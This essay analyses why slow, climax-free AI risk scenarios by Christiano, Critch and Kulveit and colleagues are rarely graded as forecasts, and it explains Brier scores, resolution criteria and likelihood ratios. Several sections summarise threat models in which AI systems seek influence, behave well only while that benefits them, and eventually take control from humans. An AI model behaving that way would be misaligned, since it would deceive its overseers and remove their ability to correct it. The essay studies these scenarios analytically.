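# Why AI futures without a climax are rarely scored or treated as forecasts

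## What climax-free AI futures are, and what makes a statement a forecast

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often describe their concerns through accounts of how the coming years or decades might go. Many of these accounts lead up to a climax, which is a single event or short period that settles the outcome, such as an AI system taking power from the people who built it. Others describe climax-free futures, in which many actors cause change over a long time and no single event decides the outcome. Such futures are usually multipolar, meaning that several powerful actors or AI systems exist and none dominates.

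Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025. Its climax comes during 2027, when a leading American laboratory automates its own research and reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project has published a scorecard for it, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. The best-known accounts without a climax appear to have no such scorecard, although the oldest of them came out six years before "AI 2027", so there has been more time to check it.

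### Three accounts without a climax

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, a major discussion site for AI risk. Part I describes a future he calls "going out with a whimper." It starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly check the result. Machine learning widens this gap, and Christiano expects institutions to drift towards what they can measure. In this future, corporations raise profits by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and fix the measures for a while, until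 the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning. Meanwhile people do get richer, informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a "discrete point" at which they agree that something is.

Only half of the post is climax-free. Part II, the "bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence and survive training because seeming helpful is a good way to get it. They behave well as long as good behaviour benefits them. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and humans permanently lose control. Christiano also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect.

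*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, gives the economic side of this more of a plot. It opens with a story called the Production Web, in which competing technology companies sell software that automates management. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it because those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, increasingly trade with one another until they need nothing from companies outside the web. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

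Critch then tells the story twice more, once with engineers automated before managers and once with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and arrives at the same ending each time. The repetition carries the argument. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is Critch's name for a tendency that persists whoever performs each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant will get there whoever happens to be in front. Competitive pressure to produce is such a process, and Critch thinks that by identifying it one can "predict or intervene upon certain features of the future" without knowing the details. That is a claim to some foresight, though of an unusual sort: people lose their place in the economy, in an order that Critch declines to specify. (The second part of the post turns to stories that play out fast.)

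*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism without a story around it: the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper starts from the premise that these systems serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. AI removes the need for people, and with it much of the influence of their votes and purchases. The damage spreads from one system to another, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape the rules. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or wanting power. Eventually people can no longer command resources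 or affect outcomes, and may be unable to keep themselves alive. The paper names Christiano and Critch among its predecessors and proposes ways to measure the loss of influence as it happens.

They also cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws the distinction closest to the one between futures with and without a climax. Under the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse." People usually treat these disruptions, such as misinformation, surveillance, manipulation and the displacement of workers, as matters of ethics or social policy. Kasirzadeh objects that the standard discussion leaves out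 this path, sometimes by definition. Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", so a slow decline can hardly qualify.

The accumulative path is not quite climax-free, since it also ends in a collapse. But by then almost any modest shock would be enough to cause it, so anyone trying to foresee the collapse would do better to watch the erosion than to guess at the shock. Christiano's Part II is similar. Part I, the slow Production Web stories and gradual disempowerment have no deciding moment at all, even in Critch's case, where everyone is dead at the end.

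### Scenarios, forecasts and scores

All of these works describe scenarios. A scenario is a described course of events, with or without a probability. A forecast is a claim about the future, with a stated or implied probability, that someone can later check. A scenario can contain forecasts, and "AI 2027" contains many. One was that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by the middle of 2025. The AI Futures Project later graded that forecast.

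Checking a forecast requires resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what would make it true or false, and by when. Forecasters judge these rules with the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. The programming forecast passes, or nearly does, though a clairvoyant might want to know whose test results count. The claim in Part I of *What failure looks like* that "human control over levers of power gradually becomes less and less effective" fails, because a clairvoyant with a perfect view of the year 2040 would have to ask which levers, whose control, and how much less effective. The claim may well turn out to be true, but two people who had lived through the same decades could disagree about whether it had.

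The usual measure for forecasts with a stated probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, she scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, but if she says 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It takes a series of questions to tell skill from luck, because even a sensible 70% forecast fails three times in ten.

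Predictions can be scored without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following issue. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, which comes to 57% with half credit for the partial hits. A tally like this doesn't distinguish bold predictions from safe ones, which is the main thing probabilities would add. But it shows that a claim needs only a deadline and wording clear enough for a verdict to be gradable.

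Under these definitions, a forecast can concern a slow trend as easily as a sudden event, provided it names the trend and the date. Some climax-free futures also come with numbers. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually loses control and goes extinct, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a forecast by any ordinary standard, although nobody could score it if humanity went extinct.

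### What kind of neglect this is

People can neglect an account of the future by not scoring it, not citing it, or citing it without treating it as a prediction. Whether climax-free accounts are neglected depends on which of these is meant.

People do cite these works. LessWrong holds a yearly vote in which established users judge which older posts have lasting value. In its *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts, and Christiano's ranked first among the site's more experienced users. More than 200 later posts and comments link to it, including literature reviews and the syllabus of an introductory course in AI safety. A version of the gradual disempowerment paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, listed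 49 citations for the original in April 2026, about fifteen months after it came out. No comparable figure exists for Christiano or Critch, because they wrote blog posts, which citation indexes cover poorly.

Some of this attention is to Part II of Christiano's post, the story about influence-seeking, rather than to the half about a future without a climax. One of the post's two reviews singles out Part II as a good description of what the reviewer is trying to avert. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an AI system might erode human oversight, also cites Christiano for the influence-seeking story. A link to the post is therefore weak evidence of interest in a future without a climax. Citations of Kulveit and colleagues do not have this problem.

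Eight papers from January to September 2026 that cite the idea are a small sample, but they give a fair impression of how it is used. Several treat gradual disempowerment as a danger to guard against. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) bases a tax proposal on it: a state that lives off AI revenue, like one that lives off oil, has little reason to look after its citizens, so legislators should act while the state still has that incentive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists it among the ways of losing control of military systems. *The Veto Variable* compares it with its own argument, in which the choices of a single AI system lead to the same end state without any competition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises it as one of several accounts of what losing control would involve.

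Other papers come closer to treating gradual disempowerment as a statement about what will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, calls it a hypothesis and examines the assumptions behind it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) projects the process to about 2049. *Memetic Capture* (2026) holds that the cultural part is "not a speculative future", because recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and worn down trust in institutions. That is close to declaring a prediction fulfilled, but without a rule, fixed beforehand, for what would count as fulfilment. The most empirical of the eight papers, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI models. It separates what it measures, which concerns individual users,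 from the "scenario" of Kulveit and colleagues, which it describes as more permanent and more structural. Its data therefore do not bear directly on the forecast.

None of the eight appears to put a probability on gradual disempowerment or to grade any part of it. The paper on military AI comes closest, suggesting that methods resembling time-series forecasting might one day detect the process early, once somebody has defined it more clearly.

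The same habit appears on the forums where the idea began. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* classifies both parts of Christiano's post and Critch's Production Web as risk models, in a group of scenarios that depend on society's failings. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, is a similar document. A threat model describes how harm could come about, and people use it to choose what to work on. The reviewers state that they weighed each model's strengths and weaknesses to help generate and prioritise research projects. That standard is reasonable, and a model can meet it whether or not the events it describes are likely. One exception to the habit is *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which calls Christiano's whimper a "prediction" for which Kulveit and colleagues supply further grounding, though it uses the word only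 in passing and is about the argument.

The neglect looks real in scoring, since none of the three works seems to have a scorecard. Dated accounts get them even from outsiders. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, marks each claim in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the race to superintelligence as right, wrong or still open. "AI 2027" also influences the questions that forecasters are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the AI Futures Project and the organisers of a yearly forecasting survey, says that the survey helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in AI capabilities. No equally prominent survey is built around the worldview of Christiano's Part I.

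People read and cite climax-free accounts as reasons for concern, but hardly anyone scores them. There are several proposed explanations. The simplest is that the accounts can't be graded, because they lack dates and probabilities and spread their causes across whole societies. Others reply that the writers were illustrating a mechanism and never offered a forecast. Some argue that nobody can forecast slow structural change over decades, however carefully they word the question. Critics of the AI risk community suspect that its habits lead it to count only a narrow range of claims as predictions. It may also be that futures circulate because they are dramatic or useful in advocacy, and that people score the ones that are already famous.

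## The view that they give nothing to score: no dates, no probabilities, diffuse causes

Nobody can grade a claim that rules nothing out by any date. Suppose a writer says in 2019 that people will gradually lose control of their institutions to AI. She can say that the process is slow if little has changed by 2026, or that it has begun if much has. If matters improve for a while, she can point out that Christiano's Part I allows for a period in which people notice the bad measures and fix them. On this view, scorecards are missing because of the claims themselves, not because of the habits of the AI risk community. The AI Futures Project could grade "AI 2027" because the scenario gives dated numbers, and anyone who tried the same with the Production Web would have no results to record.

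The same standard applies whoever describes the future, and a climax is not enough to meet it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a future in which superintelligent AI kills all humans. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticize it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. But they want predictions about the weaker systems that would come before it, and they say the book has none.

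A forecast with a date may still be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grant-maker's review of predictions that looked ten or more years ahead, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Access to what became the internet grew throughout that period and long after it, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the true figure, which was about 370. Most of the forecasters reviewed also didn't say how confident they were, which makes them harder to judge. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, she has done well if she gave each a 50% chance and badly if she gave each 90%.

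### What readers made of "What failure looks like"

The comments under *What failure looks like* contain an early version of the complaint. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, reread the post to quote the examples of influence-seeking AI he remembered in it, but found it "all very vague." He picked out a passage in which a local shock makes a few automated systems fail, which worsens the shock and makes more systems fail. He wrote that this did not constrain his expectations about what the systems would be doing, or distinguish shocks society could recover from and those it could not. He asked whether AI would first have to control the military or basic infrastructure, and ended by lowering his credence in the scenario.

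That last step is not obvious, because vagueness makes a claim harder to test without making it less likely. A vague claim is true in more possible futures than a detailed one. Lowering one's credence makes sense for a reader who had assumed that a worked-out mechanism lay behind the story and then could not find it, which may be what happened to Ngo. The passage he quoted also comes from Part II, the "bang", so the sharpest complaint about vagueness in the discussion concerns the half of the post that has a climax.

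Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had a different difficulty, which does apply to Part I. He asked whether it described a "future AI catastrophe" or current events. He thought civilisation had already lost most of its ability to pursue anything it could not measure quickly, and that the trouble began before machine learning. A later reviewer, who writes as niplav, also saw what Part I describes in present-day software that captures people's attention. Tobias Baumann, who works on how advanced technology could cause suffering, drew the opposite lesson from much the same facts. Because organisations have always chased what they can measure, he called these "perennial issues" that AI might make better or worse.

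The post doesn't settle which of them is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the philosopher of science held that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from an attempt to refute the theory, and that people must agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. He complained that psychoanalysis could accommodate any human behaviour. Part I comes close to this because good news hardly counts against its scenario. Christiano lists the appearance of prosperity among the goals that the automated economy pursues, and he told another commenter, Carl Shulman, that what people see will still look fine after things have gone off the rails. The scenario could still be true, just as an embezzler's accounts can balance, but testing it requires other evidence.

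Shulman worried that readers misunderstood how the story ends. A journalist at Vox had read Part I as a future of human irrelevance, without robot armies seizing power. Christiano answered that such armies matter in Part II and are not a short-term concern in Part I. He agreed, though, that a robot takeover would follow anyway, perhaps about a year later. He had left it out because he thought people would have lost their last chance to act by then. On that reading, Part I describes the period before a climax that it omits. Careful readers in 2019 had to ask Christiano whether his story included a takeover, so someone grading it in 2040 would have little basis for a score.

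Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the post was light on detail. But he found even its abstract stories more compelling as descriptions of the future than other writers' accounts, which he thought usually describe a world where everyone ignores the problem. His reaction suggests that an account can have too little detail to score and still persuade an expert, perhaps partly because it contains fewer details to disbelieve.

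### Two sentences and a clairvoyant

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, has spent much of his career on questions that pass the clairvoyance test. He notes in *Edge Master Class 2015* that they tend to be about small things. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who suggest questions to forecasters, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a bigger question that fails the test.

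The central sentence of Christiano's Part I is similarly hard to score. He writes that eventually "society's trajectory will be determined by powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals" and no longer by what humans intend. A clairvoyant who could see all of 2045 would still have to decide whether "trajectory" means society's economic growth, its laws, or the kind of life its members lead, and how much of it the optimisation must determine. The hardest question is how to tell the two causes apart. If shareholders want profit and their software maximises profit, then human intentions and an easily measurable goal both shape what the company does, and the sentence gives no rule for deciding which to credit. Replacing "eventually" with "by 2045" would supply a date but leave these larger problems unsolved.

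The opening sentence of Critch's Production Web story has a different problem, which is that it sets no deadline. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* starts the story with "Someday, AI researchers develop and publish an exciting new algorithm", one that combines language processing with planning. The event is fairly definite. The clairvoyant might ask who has to be excited, but she could search the future for candidates, and a reader today could argue that language models that plan their own work have already made the sentence true. But with only "someday" for a date, the sentence can never turn out false, so a scorecard of such claims would record hits and no misses. Adding "by 2030" and a standard for what the algorithm must do would fix most of this.

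Critch does give times elsewhere, but he ties them to other events in the story. In the first version, most of the companies in the web replace all their human workers "within a few years" of the web becoming self-sufficient. One of his fast versions, about decentralised autonomous organisations (programs that make business deals by themselves), is much more exact. People have deployed five of them by Day 30. By Day 150 the programs have arrangements with almost every major company, and they go on to build 10,000 free houses a day. A grader could score all of this within a year if she knew when Day 1 was, but the story gives no starting date, and Critch declines to say how fast it would go in reality.

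Probabilities are even scarcer. Christiano came closest to giving one in the comments, where he said that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. (Intent alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.) That implies a rough upper limit on how likely he thought failure was, but it doesn't divide that probability between Part I and Part II. The whole post is also conditional, since it describes what happens *if* people fail to solve intent alignment. Forecasters usually cancel a conditional question when the condition isn't met, and here they would first have to agree on how to tell whether it was met. In 2024, three years after his post, Critch put the chance of extinction at 50%, but that estimate applies only to the outcome, not to the steps leading to it.

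### Why diffuse causes leave weak evidence

Even a well-worded scenario may still be hard to test when thousands of companies, agencies and voters each contribute a little to the outcome, because the early signs may look much the same whether or not the outcome is on its way. Christiano makes this point about Part I, where in the short term the forces taking control from humans resemble corporate lobbying or officials who serve themselves. Forecasters can express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing some piece of evidence if the scenario is true divided by its probability if things are carrying on as usual. To update a belief, they convert it into odds and multiply by the ratio.

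In an example with invented figures, someone gives the Production Web a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that companies have handed more decisions to software. She would expect this with probability 0.9 if the Production Web were coming and 0.8 if it were not, so the news multiplies her odds by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and raises her belief from 10% to about 11%. If she learned instead that a group of companies without any human staff now trades almost entirely within the group, she might give this a probability of 0.5 under the scenario and 0.02 otherwise. That would multiply her odds by 25 and raise her belief from 10% to about 74%.

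| Invented evidence | Probability under the scenario | Probability under business as usual | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes, if she sees it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hand more decisions to software | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| Companies without staff trade mostly with one another | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% | 5% |

She would need 27 or 28 weak observations to change her belief as much as one strong observation would. They would also have to be independent, which they rarely are in a story about diffuse causes. If one competitive pressure leads banks, shops and law firms to automate at the same time, she has seen the same thing three times. An ordinary trend can count against a slow scenario, but only if it stops. As the last column shows, if companies stopped handing decisions to software, that would cut her belief roughly in half, because she was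 nearly certain that they would continue.

A forecaster will probably never see strong evidence for a scenario. If she gives the scenario a 10% chance, and thinks companies without staff have a 50% chance of starting to trade mostly with one another if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false, the overall chance of such trading is only 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 7%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, ask question writers to balance how much an event would change a forecast against how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's estimate of the risk of human extinction by nuclear war, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the estimate. A good question is about an event somewhere between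 these two.

The ratio also depends on the rival view. If software takes over the management of large firms, someone who thinks AI will remain a minor office tool should seriously doubt that view, but someone who expects complete automation and thinks it will go well should not, because she and Critch both expected it. They disagree about what happens late in the story, once the automated companies no longer need to please people. Many takeover stories share this problem, since their early parts describe AI getting better and people using it more.

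### Critch's reply: the end without the steps

Critch would probably reject the idea that his account gives a forecaster nothing, because he thinks one can foresee the end without knowing the steps. His three slow versions differ in whose work is automated first (managers' in 1a, engineers' in 1b) and in what happens to the banks. Companies abandon them for digital currencies in 1a, while in 1c the banks partly automate themselves. He thinks all three end the same way because competitive pressure acts as a control loop, which returns a process to its course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If one company hesitates, a rival that automated sooner takes its customers.

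Insurers make this type of prediction when they say roughly how many drivers will crash next year without being able to name one of them. But insurers work from records of earlier years, whereas Critch has three stories whose endings he wrote himself. Their agreement shows how robust he believes the process is, but it isn't evidence that he is right. One reviewer, who has every student he mentors read the post, still doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object. Critch himself mentions research which found that competition has sometimes led industries to raise their safety standards.

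Each path that Critch adds also makes his claim harder to prove false. The claim that one of the paths will happen is always at least as probable as any single path. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives 10% to the version with managers first, 8% to the one with engineers first and 7% to the one in which banks adapt. If the versions are mutually exclusive, she must give 25% to the claim that one of the three will happen. But she loses some early checks. If engineers turn out to be the first to go, anyone who had bet on version 1a alone would know years before the end that it was wrong, while the broader claim could still be true.

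Popper thought this trade-off was unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the more content a theory has, the more ways it can be wrong, which makes it both less probable and easier to test. He concluded that science should prefer bold, improbable theories, such as Einstein's prediction that starlight bends as it passes the sun. If Popper is right, Shah may have been able to believe the abstract version, and Ngo unable to use it, because it had so little content. Someone deciding which dangers to prepare for might reasonably side with Shah, but a grader needs a claim specific enough to test.

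Critch's broad claim still has some content, because the three versions share more than their last paragraph. In all of them, companies that hold back from automation fall behind. Version 1c adds that countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance, and Christiano says nearly the same in Part I about states that "put on the brakes". Together, these claims imply that nobody can opt out for long. Someone could turn that into a question with a deadline, such as whether most of the countries that require human approval for certain company decisions in 2028 will have either dropped the rule or lost share of world output by 2035. The account also rules some outcomes out, since the reviewer could describe a world with sluggish incumbents and angry customers in which Critch is wrong.

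### Dates that somebody could have added

Forecasting researchers have long known that they can seldom score the questions people care about most. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. For example, policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but that question fails the clairvoyance test. He suggests breaking it into smaller questions that pass, on topics such as fishing rights, defence spending and clashes around particular islands, though none would settle much alone. He would also have rival camps write the questions. Each side would propose ten or twenty that it expected to answer better than its opponents, and say in advance how far the results would change its mind.

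Karger and colleagues describe a cluster for a future much like one without a climax, in which rapid progress in AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015 experts nominated three early warning signs, which they chose to be closely related to the outcome but only loosely related to one another. So a slow economic change that many employers bring about can have a date and a list of things to watch. The difficulty is choosing the list, and Karger and colleagues admit that nobody has an objective way to check whether the experts chose well.

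They also propose a way to compare candidate early questions before anyone knows the answers. Forecasters estimate the probability of a later event twice, first assuming the answer to the early question is yes, then assuming it is no. The question's score, which they call the Evidence Ratio, is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. In their illustration, the early question is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and the later event is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The average estimate for that growth is 45% if AI passes the threshold and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasters typically differ by ten points in both cases, the ratio is 35 / 10 = 3.5. If the early question is instead whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, the average estimate is 15% either way, so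 the ratio is zero.

Parts of Christiano's post could be turned into forecasts that can be scored. He contrasts reducing *reported* crime with preventing crime, and expects police forces to drift towards the first. Several countries collect both police figures and surveys asking people whether they have been victims of crime, so a forecaster could predict how far the two will diverge by 2035. Such a forecast can be graded even if the causes are diffuse. Billions of people and companies emit carbon dioxide and none of them decides its concentration in the air, yet the 1972 forecast is easy to grade because everyone accepts the instrument that measures it. There is no such instrument for human influence over institutions, although Kulveit and colleagues have suggested how to begin building one.

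Where no instrument exists to measure an outcome, Tetlock suggests asking forecasters what a panel of experts will conclude on a fixed date. For Part I, this could provide evidence for Christiano's prediction but not against it. A panel that announced a loss of control would support the prediction, but a divided panel would also be consistent with it, because he expects informed people to disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong.

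Adding dates takes work, which may partly explain why nobody has done it. Open Philanthropy says that turning a loose expectation into a precise forecast can take a lot of skill and effort, and admits that many of its own staff's forecasts about grants are too imprecise to judge, because the most important factors would take too much effort to pin down. It would be unfair to expect a blogger to do work that a foundation with a professional interest in forecasting finds too demanding, but someone else could do it. In Tetlock's tournament, intelligence staff and later a team of political scientists wrote the questions, and other people answered them. Gradual change can also be described by date, as Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" did in 2021 by going through the coming years one at a time. The lack of dates explains the lack of scorecards well, but not why neither Christiano nor any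 of his many readers seems to have supplied dates in more than seven years.

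## The view that their authors were illustrating, not forecasting

Perhaps Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and his colleagues gave no dates because they weren't forecasting. A fire-safety instructor who explains how flames spread from a pan to the curtains isn't predicting a fire in anyone's kitchen, so it would make no sense to check a year later whether she was right. If they wrote in the same spirit, people who use their work to choose research projects are reading it correctly, and scoring it as a forecast would be a mistake.

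### What Christiano told Shulman

The best evidence for this view is Christiano's 2019 exchange with Carl Shulman in the comments under *What failure looks like*. Shulman complained that the phrasing "systematically misleads readers" about the robot armies he thought the story implied. He thought Christiano had focused so much on how the world gets onto a bad path that he didn't say where it leads.

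Christiano accepted much of this. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change, so a society that could no longer steer itself would soon be in far worse trouble. "In that sense Part I is misleading," he wrote, because the period it describes could look brief to an onlooker. He doubted that anyone would care much about the events of 2048 and 2049 if there were a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy) in 2050. He thought the most misleading sentence was the last one in Part I, which skips from the loss of control to the time when people "spread through the stars".

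He gave three reasons for dwelling on such a short period. The first was that people can still change the outcome then, whereas it is much too late once robot armies are killing everyone. He thought a sensible reader would react to the story "robots kill everyone" with disbelief, and would blame what happened earlier, when everything got out of control.

His second reason was that robot armies make the alignment problem look easier than it is. He thought much discussion of AI safety was about how to give an AI an objective that stops it from killing people. He expected developers to manage that, for instance by training systems to act in ways that people would rate as acceptable on video. But the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because by then the problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. Readers who picture robot armies therefore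 become optimistic about solutions that he considered obviously inadequate.

Lastly, he was trying to describe the part of the picture that would be reasonably accurate whatever his views on the singularity.

Directing attention to the time for action and correcting a misconception about alignment are teaching aims. They would justify the emphasis even if the events were improbable. But only someone who wants to be right about the future needs a description that holds up under different assumptions about the singularity. So the exchange supports the illustration view less than the word "misleading" suggests.

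Another commenter, Wei Dai, listed futures that the post leaves out, such as AI propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and worried that readers would take one vivid story for the only danger. Christiano answered that he wanted to show failure in a world of "business as usual". Readers could then separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or very sudden progress. Such a baseline is useful for argument even if nobody expects the world to follow it.

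### What Christiano thought most likely

Elsewhere in the discussion, though, Christiano describes his aim as a forecaster would. The post opens with the standard image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He writes that this is "probably not what failure will look like", and promises "a more realistic picture". When Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make old problems worse, Christiano replied that he was mostly trying to describe what he thought was "in fact most likely to go wrong". He told Shulman he was imagining "the most probable cases where people fail".

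These claims about probability are conditional on failure, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone puts the chance of failure at 30% and thinks 40% of failures would look like Part I. She then gives Part I a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Part I may be the most likely way to fail, but she is still 88% confident that it won't happen, so she can honestly call it both an illustration and a forecast.

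Christiano thought people would probably solve alignment well enough, so he thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which AI systems go a long time without killing anyone or tampering with cameras but still pursue the wrong things. He pointed out that someone who expects everything to go badly would find total failure more realistic.

Shulman thought such near misses were unstable. He thought that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better aligned ones and reverse harms such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If people had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stay under human control. Rohin Shah also expected people to solve the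 problem in Part I by default, because they could use better AI to improve their own reasoning.

A fire instructor's example is only an illustration, so it would make no sense to call it unstable. But Christiano had just told Shulman his median outcome, and Shulman replied with his own view of what would happen. Someone could look for evidence of who is right, because Christiano's view allows for a long period in which AI systems mostly behave well while people are unable to change society's course, and Shulman's does not. Christiano thought this period might last only about a year, though, which would give a grader little time to notice it.

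### The probabilities he gave later

Christiano has since put numbers on AI risk. Fortune (2023) reported his remark on the Bankless podcast that there might be "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He published a fuller list the same year, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces. In it he gives a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The total has three parts:

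| Way of going wrong | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Some other mistake during rapid change, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

Christiano gave no separate probability for the whimper. A commenter under the 2019 post quoted a later clarification in which he treats catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking. That would put the worst forms of Part I in the 22% for takeover, together with Part II and the sudden coup he had called unlikely. The 15% for other mistakes covers people driving themselves crazy and making unwise commitments, which could also happen gradually and without a deciding moment. Christiano's forecasts therefore cover futures without a climax, but they don't show how likely he thought those futures were.

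He also asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and wrote that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. If the event happens, the first answer would get a Brier score of 0.45 and the second 0.12, so his score would depend heavily on the day somebody asked him. The ten-year limit is a problem too, because the ten years start when AI makes human labour obsolete, and people might disagree about when that happened.

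In November 2026 Christiano became much more specific about time. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible. Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

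These are clearly forecasts, but scoring them would reveal less than one might expect. A 50% forecast earns the same score whatever happens, and the outcome of this one also depends on how fast companies move. If there is no takeover by November 2027, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001, so the scores barely differ. The superintelligence estimate is more informative, since a one-in-three forecast scores 0.44 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't.

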